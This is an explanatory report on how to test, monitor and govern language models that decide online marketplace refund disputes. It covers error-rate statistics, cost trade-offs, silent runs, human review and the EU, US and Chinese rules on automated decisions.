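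Removing the decisive evidence sometimes makes a question impossible to answer from the file, and the system should then ask for more evidence or apply the burden of proof. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) measures how often an automated credit-check system decides without responses from all the sources it needs. A simple system did so in 55.1 percent of 3,582 such cases, and one with an extra checking layer did so in 6.5 percent. A dispute test could similarly count how often a model treats a fact as proved after the tester has removed the only evidence for it.

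Software can produce altered copies quickly, but people have to check them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, 2026) tests models that grade other AI systems, using a program that rewrites answers, changes their layout and length, or reverses their correct label. In one part, software altered 16 conversations to contain a violation, and people had to correct 14 of them. None of the four grading models was reliable throughout, and layout changes such as extra blank lines tended to cause the most trouble. Most of the tests used only ten examples, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability.

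#### Testing the effect of past cases

If a system gives the model similar past disputes, the tester should alter those too. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs. It never approved the request when the prompt included three similar past requests marked as denied, and always approved it when the same three were marked as approved.

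Across all 65 close calls, changing the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. A wrong decision in the marketplace's records could therefore lead to more wrong decisions, even if the prompt tells the model to follow the written rules.

The largest Claude and GPT models in the study, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no clear tendency to follow the recorded outcomes. But the facts of the past cases still affected their decisions. When the researchers removed the outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models unexpectedly approved fewer requests after seeing past cases with strong claims than after seeing ones with weak claims. One possible reason is contrast, because having only ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to living in a flat with no running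 water.

Giving the models correctly labelled past cases from a searchable store, rather than none, lowered their agreement with the human answers by 20 points for Opus and 15 for Sol. The disputes were close calls, and the past cases were mostly near-copies written by the researchers, so the effect may be smaller with real records. A marketplace can measure the effect by running its test with and without past cases.

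### How many disputes are enough?

Suppose a system makes no wrongful refusals in *n* independent test disputes. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without this mistake, the marketplace can say that the error rate is probably under 1 percent, but it can't say that the system never makes the mistake. A rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 1,000 errors in 100,000 similar disputes. To claim a rate under 0.1 percent, the marketplace would need about 3,000 trials without the mistake.

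A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 percent, and three failures raise it to about 2.6 percent. The usual formula for error bars works poorly here because, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, its range shrinks towards zero when a score approaches 0 or 100 percent. A perfect score on ten cases therefore seems to have no uncertainty, when the upper bound on the error rate is actually 26 percent. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which don't have this problem.

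The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 disputes ten times each gives 300 verdicts, but a model that misreads one type of listing may do so in all ten runs. In the 3/n rule, n is therefore 30, and the bound is about 10 percent. The eight versions of the sewing machine dispute aren't independent of each other either.

Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If a system makes no errors on 200 disputes that sellers should win and 100 that buyers should win, the upper bound is 1.5 percent for its rate of wrongful refunds and 3 percent for its rate of wrongful refusals. An error-free test on missing parcels, however large, provides no bound for disputes over damage.

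### Weighing wrongful refunds against wrongful refusals

A wrongful refund takes money from a seller who should have won, and a wrongful refusal leaves a buyer without money they are owed. Accuracy counts the two errors equally. The invented example below compares two systems on 1,000 disputes, of which sellers should win 600 and buyers 400.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds, of 600 | 90 (15%) | 30 (5%) |
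| Wrongful refusals, of 400 | 30 (7.5%) | 80 (20%) |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89% |
| Total cost if each error costs $40 | $4,800 | $4,400 |
| Total cost if a wrongful refusal costs $60 | $5,400 | $6,000 |

System B is better if both errors are equally costly. System A makes 60 more wrongful refunds but 50 fewer wrongful refusals, so it is better if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.2 times (60/50) as costly as a wrongful refund. The marketplace should publish both error rates as well as the total, because the total doesn't show that System B refuses one in five buyers who deserve a refund. With real disputes, the tester can use the amount in each case instead of an average.

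The costs also have to fit the marketplace's standard of proof. If the buyer has a probability *q* of being in the right, a refund has the lower expected cost when

q × cost of a wrongful refusal > (1 − q) × cost of a wrongful refund

If a wrongful refusal costs $60 and a wrongful refund costs $40, the system should pay whenever *q*, the probability that the buyer is owed a refund, is above 40 percent. This conflicts with a rule requiring "conclusive evidence" from buyers. If "conclusive" means 90 percent certain, the rule implies that a wrongful refund is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Few marketplaces would describe their rule that way, so working out the costs may lead them to change it. They should resolve the conflict themselves rather than leave the tester to quietly choose a cut-off.

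A marketplace may also be tempted to count only its own losses, such as the future spending of buyers who leave. This would favour whichever side can more easily shop or sell elsewhere. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) recommends that studies of fraud systems report the decision threshold, running costs and at least one measure of the effect on people. For consumer disputes, a good measure of that effect would be the number of people wrongly refused a refund.

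### Running silently beside staff

A silent run tests the system on live cases, because even carefully chosen old disputes can differ from new ones. The system decides each case alongside staff, but nobody sees or acts on its verdicts. Hospitals test some AI this way. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists couldn't see the system's outputs, so the outputs couldn't affect anyone's treatment. Hiding the verdicts from dispute staff also helps because staff who saw them might start agreeing with them.

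It's not enough to count how often the system and staff agree. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 2,000 live disputes. Experts review 150 of the disagreements and find that the system was wrong in 90. They also review 150 of the 1,700 agreements and find that both were wrong in six. The estimated number of errors by the system is

300 × 90/150 + 1,700 × 6/150 = 180 + 68 = 248

So the system was wrong in about 12.4 percent of cases. Treating every disagreement as a system error would give 15 percent, and reviewing only the disagreements would give 9 percent. Staff were wrong in about 188 cases, or 9.4 percent, which includes the other 120 disagreements and an estimated 68 errors they shared with the system. The number of shared errors is the least certain figure, since six out of 150 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 2 to 8 percent.

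Finding out how people will respond to the system requires a limited live trial, in which it decides a small random share of cases, because a silent run can't show this. Buyers may learn that the system gives a lot of weight to videos, and fraudsters may find an image editor whose edits it can't detect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting stopping conditions in advance. A marketplace could stop the trial if experts find more than three wrongful refusals in the first 100 they check.

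The trial also has to measure how many decisions are correct. *SHERLOCK* (2025) reports a live test at JD.com in which an AI system prepared risk cases for review. The average review time fell from 15.24 minutes to 3.13, and experts accepted 82 percent of the system's output, compared with 31 percent for the older software. Neither figure measures correctness, and faster reviews could also mean that experts checked less.

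### Retesting and monitoring

The marketplace should rerun the paired tests and the expert-labelled cases whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the rules, the store of past cases or the way it compresses images. It should compare individual verdicts as well as total scores with those from before the change, and count how many verdicts changed in favour of each side.

A stronger model still needs a full retest. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failures improved only slightly. The researchers also found that mistakes in a customer-service test's answer key distorted some results. So when a new version disagrees with an expert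 answer that earlier versions matched, the tester should check the expert answer too.

After a rule change, experts have to relabel the affected disputes. Keeping the old labels would penalise the model for following the new rule.

Monitoring live verdicts is harder, because the marketplace usually doesn't know which ones are wrong. A sudden rise in the share of disputes that buyers win is a useful warning of a fault in the system, but it could also come from a bad batch of phones. Experts should regularly review a random sample of verdicts, including ones that nobody appealed.

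Random reviews will rarely catch a good forgery, since the reviewer may believe it too. Planting known fakes solves this problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a similar practice already used at airports. Software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

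Staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center invent whole cases, with evidence that resembles real casework, and submit them through the normal process (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). This tests the entire laboratory, not just the analyst. A marketplace could use test accounts to submit invented disputes, some with fabricated photographs and some with genuine ones. The files would go through the same upload, compression and record checks as any other claim, and no real seller would lose money.

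With 100 planted fakes a month, a detection rate of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The marketplace would probably notice a fall to 40 percent within a month, but it would need several months to detect a fall to 55 percent.

### Is this too expensive for small claims?

It seems excessive to have three experts study a dispute over a $10 phone case. But the cost of the test is spread over all the disputes that the system later decides. If three experts each spend 15 minutes on 600 disputes and earn $40 an hour, the labels cost

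600 × 3 × 0.25 × $40 = $18,000

Running eight versions of each of 600 disputes ten times would take 48,000 runs, or $2,400 at 5 cents each. For a marketplace with a million disputes a year, that is about a quarter of a cent per dispute. Writing and checking the altered copies might triple the cost. If the test helped cut wrong verdicts from 3 to 2 percent, and each dispute was over $10, the people who should have won would lose $100,000 less a year.

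The cost objection is much stronger for a small platform. With 2,000 disputes a year, the same test would cost over $10 per dispute, more than some of the claims are worth. Such a platform could share a test set with others, or rely on a supplier's results and check a smaller sample under its own rules. It would have to accept a weaker conclusion from the smaller sample, since 60 cases without an error only support the claim that the error rate is under 5 percent.

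A tester can reduce the cost by reusing the expert labels, which remain valid until the rules change, so retesting a new model mostly takes computing time. The tester can also run all eight versions on 100 disputes instead of 600. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which a model scores every case and people score only a sample, with more human reviews for the types of case where the model's scores predict people's scores poorly. A marketplace could spend less expert time on missing parcels with clear tracking and more on disputes over an item's condition.

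Rare errors are the most expensive to measure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models' failures on arithmetic word problems were concentrated in a small set of inputs. The researchers tested those inputs more often, corrected for the oversampling, and estimated error rates of 0.01 to 0.1 percent with far fewer trials. They could generate endless problems with known answers, which nobody can do for real disputes. At the expert rates above, labelling 3,000 disputes to support a claim of "under 0.1 percent" would cost $90,000. That could be reasonable for a large marketplace's most expensive disputes, but it is hard to justify for disputes over phone cases.

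## Which disputes can be left to a model, and which need a person?

A model can reasonably decide a low-value dispute that depends on an independent record and a clear rule, provided the loser can have a person review the decision. A high-value dispute over the condition of used goods needs a person from the start. A marketplace can't rely on the model's apparent confidence to decide which disputes need a person. Even when all 17 simulated jurors in CyberJurors voted for the seller, the real jury disagreed in about one case in eight.

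### Deciding only some of the cases

In selective decision-making, a system decides only the kinds of cases where its tested error rate is low and passes the rest to a person. The marketplace sets the cut-off using old cases with known answers, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to decline cases.

A marketplace with a simulated jury could use the margin of the vote to decide which disputes need a person. CyberJurors' unanimous votes for the seller matched the real jury 87.9 percent of the time, about 20 percentage points more than its 14–3 votes did. Sun and colleagues compare this favorably with their human volunteers' 80.3 percent, which is unfair to the volunteers because their figure includes the near-ties. The volunteers would probably have scored higher too if they could have skipped the cases they found hard.

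If a marketplace automated only the unanimous votes for sellers, every disagreement with the real jury would leave a buyer without a refund that the jury would have granted. Another real jury might have refused some of those refunds, but probably not most of them.

With a looser cut-off, the system decides more cases but makes more mistakes. The table below uses invented shares for each margin, chosen so that the last row matches CyberJurors' overall error rate of 27.1 percent.

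| The system decides if the vote is | Cases decided, of 1,000 | Errors | Error rate | Cases left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–0 | 400 | 48 | 12% | 600 |
| 14–3 or wider | 750 | 153 | 20% | 250 |
| Any majority | 1,000 | 271 | 27% | 0 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds 350 cases, and the system gets 105 of them, or 30 percent, wrong. The overall error rate rises only from 12 to 20 percent because the average includes the easy cases, which the system handles well. A marketplace should therefore look at the error rate among the cases it is adding.

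If the marketplace accepts at most 5 percent errors, even the strictest cut-off produces too many. One model plays all 17 jurors, so a unanimous verdict isn't stronger evidence. A panel of different models could still accept a forgery unanimously, as all four models did with many of Tan and colleagues' generated photographs.

Some unanimous votes also come only after discussion, so a final 17 to 0 may have started as 10 to 7. These votes are probably less reliable than those that were unanimous from the start. A marketplace could easily check this by recording the first vote and testing the two groups separately.

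### When is a person worth the cost?

A person also makes mistakes, and takes longer. Human review pays for itself when

(model's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose a human review costs $10 and, to use invented error rates, a person is wrong on 7 percent of unanimous cases and 13 percent of 14–3 cases. The model is wrong on 12 percent of unanimous cases, so a review is worth paying for if an error costs more than $200 (10 / 0.05). On 14–3 cases the model is wrong 33 percent of the time, and the threshold falls to $50 (10 / 0.20). A single cut-off for all disputes is therefore wasteful, because the same vote can be good enough for a dispute over a phone case but not for one over a phone.

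A wrong decision does more harm when the goods are expensive, when the marketplace can't correct it later, and when the loser has no realistic way to complain. The error rate depends on the evidence and the wording of the rule, and a marketplace can check both before it runs any model.

| | Suits a model | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A $15 phone case | A $900 camera lens |
| Reversibility | The marketplace can still pay the loser from its own funds | The verdict closes an account, or a court can enforce it |
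| Evidence | A carrier's scan, or the platform's own chat log | Photographs that one party took and selected |
| Rule | "Refund if there is no delivery scan within 30 days" | "Serious mismatch" with "conclusive evidence" |

A dispute can be left to a model without being in the left-hand column on every row. A photograph of a cracked $12 mug is weak evidence, but the marketplace could bear the loss itself and let the model order a refund. Small claims can add up, though. The man in Hengshan obtained 16,000 yuan through claims for individual pieces of fruit, so the marketplace should total an account's recent claims and send the next one to a person once the total passes a limit.

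### A missing parcel and a scratched lens

Suppose a buyer pays $25 for a phone case that never arrives. Under the marketplace's rules, the seller has to prove delivery. The carrier's record shows that someone created a label three weeks ago but the parcel never moved, and the seller hasn't replied. The buyer should get a refund. An ordinary program could decide this, and a language model adds only the ability to read the messages, in case the buyer mentioned that a neighbour took the parcel in. If the parcel turns up later, the marketplace can charge the buyer again.

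This kind of case goes wrong when the record establishes a slightly different fact from the one in dispute. In *eBay's buyer protection loophole leaves a customer empty-handed*, Elliott, a consumer advocate, describes a buyer who paid $152 for a small computer. Tracking showed a delivery in the buyer's ZIP code, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour. The buyer said that the postal service had confirmed the parcel wasn't addressed to him, and that eBay refused to phone the number he gave them to check this. eBay refunded him within days of an enquiry from Elliott. The article doesn't include the seller's side, and nothing suggests that a language model was involved, but a model with the same tracking data and the same rule could have made the same mistake.

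An automatic verdict for the seller should therefore require a match with the full address, not just the ZIP code. If the buyer says the carrier contradicts its own record, the case should go to someone who can contact the carrier.

Suppose the item is a used camera lens, sold for $900 as "excellent". The seller has a photograph of clean glass taken before shipping, and the buyer has one showing a deep scratch. The rule requires conclusive evidence of a serious mismatch. A model can still check whether the same serial number appears in both photographs, put the messages in order and point out that neither picture has a reliable date.

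A person can then hold the payment and have the lens sent in for inspection. If the model alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time and a person with the inspection report 10 percent, the inspection saves $180 on average (0.20 × $900), well above its cost of $60. For a $100 lens it would save only $20, less than it costs. The inspection would show whether the scratch is real and whether this is the right lens, but possibly not who scratched it, so the person may still have to decide by the burden of proof.

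### Which organisations let AI recommend or decide?

The best-documented system is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which opened in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes that need only documents (American Arbitration Association, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that this excludes any case that depends on a witness's credibility. Both parties have to agree to use the system; otherwise they get ordinary arbitration.

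The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. The parties submit their claims, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and each party can correct the summary.
2. The AI produces a timeline and an account of the main issues, on which the parties can comment.
3. It analyses each issue for a human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis.
4. It drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, changes it as needed and issues the final version.

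A marketplace could usefully copy the first step, in which the parties check the AI's summary, because a buyer would quickly notice if it left out a defect such as a cracked hinge. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

Marketplaces and payment companies are less specific. eBay's *User Privacy Notice* (2025) lists customer service, fraud detection and compliance checks among its uses of AI. Deciding refund disputes isn't on the list, but the list is too general to rule it out. eBay does seem to use AI for some judgements about sellers. Morton's *eBay Uses AI To Detect Sellers Skirting Cancellation Policies* reports that a seller received a warning about cancelled orders, saying AI had made the judgement. The seller said there had been no cancellations.

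PayPal (2026) reserves the right in its buyer protection terms to decide claims "in its sole discretion", which could cover a decision by either staff or a program. Visa's tools, described earlier, draft and summarise for the people handling a dispute. Automation goes furthest on some Chinese platforms, where workers say small refund-only claims are paid automatically and staff are involved only afterwards or not at all.

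### A refund decision isn't an arbitration award

An error in an arbitration award is much harder to undo than an error in a marketplace's decision, which justifies having a human arbitrator even in simple cases. A marketplace decides disputes under its contract with its users and moves money that it controls, and the loser can usually still go to a bank or a court. An arbitration award binds both parties, and a court can enforce it. In the United States, a court can set an award aside for reasons such as fraud or evident partiality, but not normally because the arbitrator got the facts wrong.

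The EU's AI Act classes certain systems used by courts, or in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, as high-risk. Their developers and users then have duties that include testing, documentation and human oversight. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) analyses the draft guidelines on which systems are covered, published by the European Commission in May 2026. Under the draft, a system is covered if it helps to interpret the facts or apply the law, even if a person makes the decision. This includes software that drafts awards, but not software that only organises evidence or produces a chronology.

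The outcome must also have legal effects for the parties, which is usually true of arbitration but not of mediation. According to Aceris Law, the draft guidelines also count ombudsmen and complaints boards as forms of dispute resolution. A marketplace's own refund desk probably isn't covered, because the guidelines refer to an "impartial" body and the marketplace has a stake in the sale, but the guidelines don't settle the point. None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed them for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

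Other rules already apply:

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover a platform's refund decision? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | May 2018 | Yes, if software alone decides and the effect on an individual is legal or similarly significant | In contract cases, a right to human intervention and to contest the decision |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | February 2024 | Not normally; it covers removed listings and suspended accounts | Qualified staff must supervise complaints, and software can't decide them alone |
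| EU directive on consumer dispute bodies | July 2015 | No, only approved independent bodies | Independent and impartial people in charge |
| China's personal information law, Article 24 | November 2021 | Yes, if software alone decides and the effect on the person is major | A right to an explanation and to refuse such a decision |

It's unclear whether losing a $15 refund is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a company would find it harder to argue that losing $900 isn't. Having a person simply confirm the software's answer may not avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that staff nearly always follow could also be an automated decision.

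American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Card issuers must investigate billing errors within fixed time limits, but the rules don't require a person to decide. Companies must also honour the guarantees they advertise, a point Elliott makes about eBay's guarantee. From January 2027, businesses must follow California's rules on automated decisions, which cover areas such as lending, housing and employment but don't clearly extend to refunds. China's e-commerce law lets platforms run their own dispute procedures but requires public rules and fair decisions.

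Independent bodies therefore have the strictest duties, but most consumers take their disputes to a platform, which has more to gain from the outcome than an independent body does.

### Speed, cost and access

Courts have never been practical for most consumer disputes. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe how online dispute resolution emerged in the 1990s because distant parties with small claims had no other practical way to resolve them, and how eBay was early to automate it. For a $15 claim, the alternative to a model's verdict is often a quick form response or giving up.

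Models are cheap enough for such claims. At $1 per million tokens, the full CyberJurors jury would cost about 62 cents per dispute, since it used about 620,000 tokens. A trimmed version of a single juror used about 19,000 tokens, or about 2 cents' worth, and was right 66 percent of the time on the tuning cases. A model could also answer in minutes, while a volunteer jury takes days.

Savings are smaller when a person still decides. In early figures for construction disputes, the American Arbitration Association reports that its system resolves cases 20 to 25 percent faster and cuts costs by at least 35 percent. Even if those savings carried over to consumer cases, cutting a $300 procedure to $195 wouldn't make it affordable for someone who is owed $15. For the smallest claims, most of the benefit comes from letting the model decide first and using people for appeals.

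### Reviewers who approve by habit

Human review corrects errors only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Their trust may be justified, or people who already trusted AI may use it more. That trust could also make a reviewer read the hundredth draft less carefully than the first. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

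A marketplace cannot tell how often a model is wrong from the share of its recommendations that staff overturn. Suppose staff overturn 3 percent, always correctly. The model may have been wrong in 3 percent of cases and staff caught every error, or wrong in 10 percent and staff missed most of them. The marketplace can check how many errors staff catch by planting some recommendations that it knows are wrong. It can also have reviewers write down their own verdict on a sample of cases before they see the model's.

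Having staff review every dispute may be worse than having them review fewer. With 100 hours of staff time for 1,000 disputes, each gets six minutes. If the model decides the 750 clearest cases without review, the other 250 get 24 minutes each, which is long enough to open the photographs and phone a courier.

### Appeals that nobody reads

A right of appeal does little good if the loser can't use it. In one case taken to the Financial Ombudsman Service, eBay told a seller that she could appeal against a refund, but not online, and then told her that she couldn't appeal at all. The buyer of the small computer also tried to appeal, and got his money only after a columnist intervened. These cases don't show how often appeals fail, because people rarely write to an ombudsman or a columnist about an appeal that worked.

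eBay itself has acknowledged a broader failure in a related area. Morton, in *eBay Rolls Out New Feedback Removal Policy, Promises Human Review Of Requests*, reports that an eBay vice-president conceded that automation had often refused requests to remove feedback that should have qualified, and that sellers had no option to appeal. eBay then promised that people would review the requests. This concerned ratings and not refunds, but it shows that a company can introduce automatic refusals without a working appeal and notice the problem only after sellers complain.

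A marketplace that uses a model needs to hear appeals that claim the decision was mistaken, as well as those that offer new information, because models can overlook pictures. eBay asks cross-border sellers who appeal to provide new information, which doesn't help a seller whose packing video was in the file all along but went unnoticed. PayPal may also hear an appeal if the user believes there was an error in the decision-making. The person hearing the appeal should start from the original file, since a model's summary could leave out whatever the model missed the first time.

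### Who chooses the model?

A marketplace that chooses its own adjudicator can choose a model that favors it. In the Lemon disputes, changing only the model version eliminated most of the customers' wins. There is no evidence that any company has chosen a model for this reason, but customers would have no way of finding out if one had.

Human arbitration raises a similar concern, because the company usually names the arbitration body in its standard terms. Consumers have sued the American Arbitration Association in Arizona, accusing it of monopolising consumer arbitration. According to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*, the association has asked the court to dismiss the case and says the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into.

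An outside body could reduce the conflict of interest by testing several models on the marketplace's expert-labelled disputes and approving those whose wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals both stay below published limits. The marketplace could then choose among the approved models on price, but would need new approval before switching to a different version of a model.
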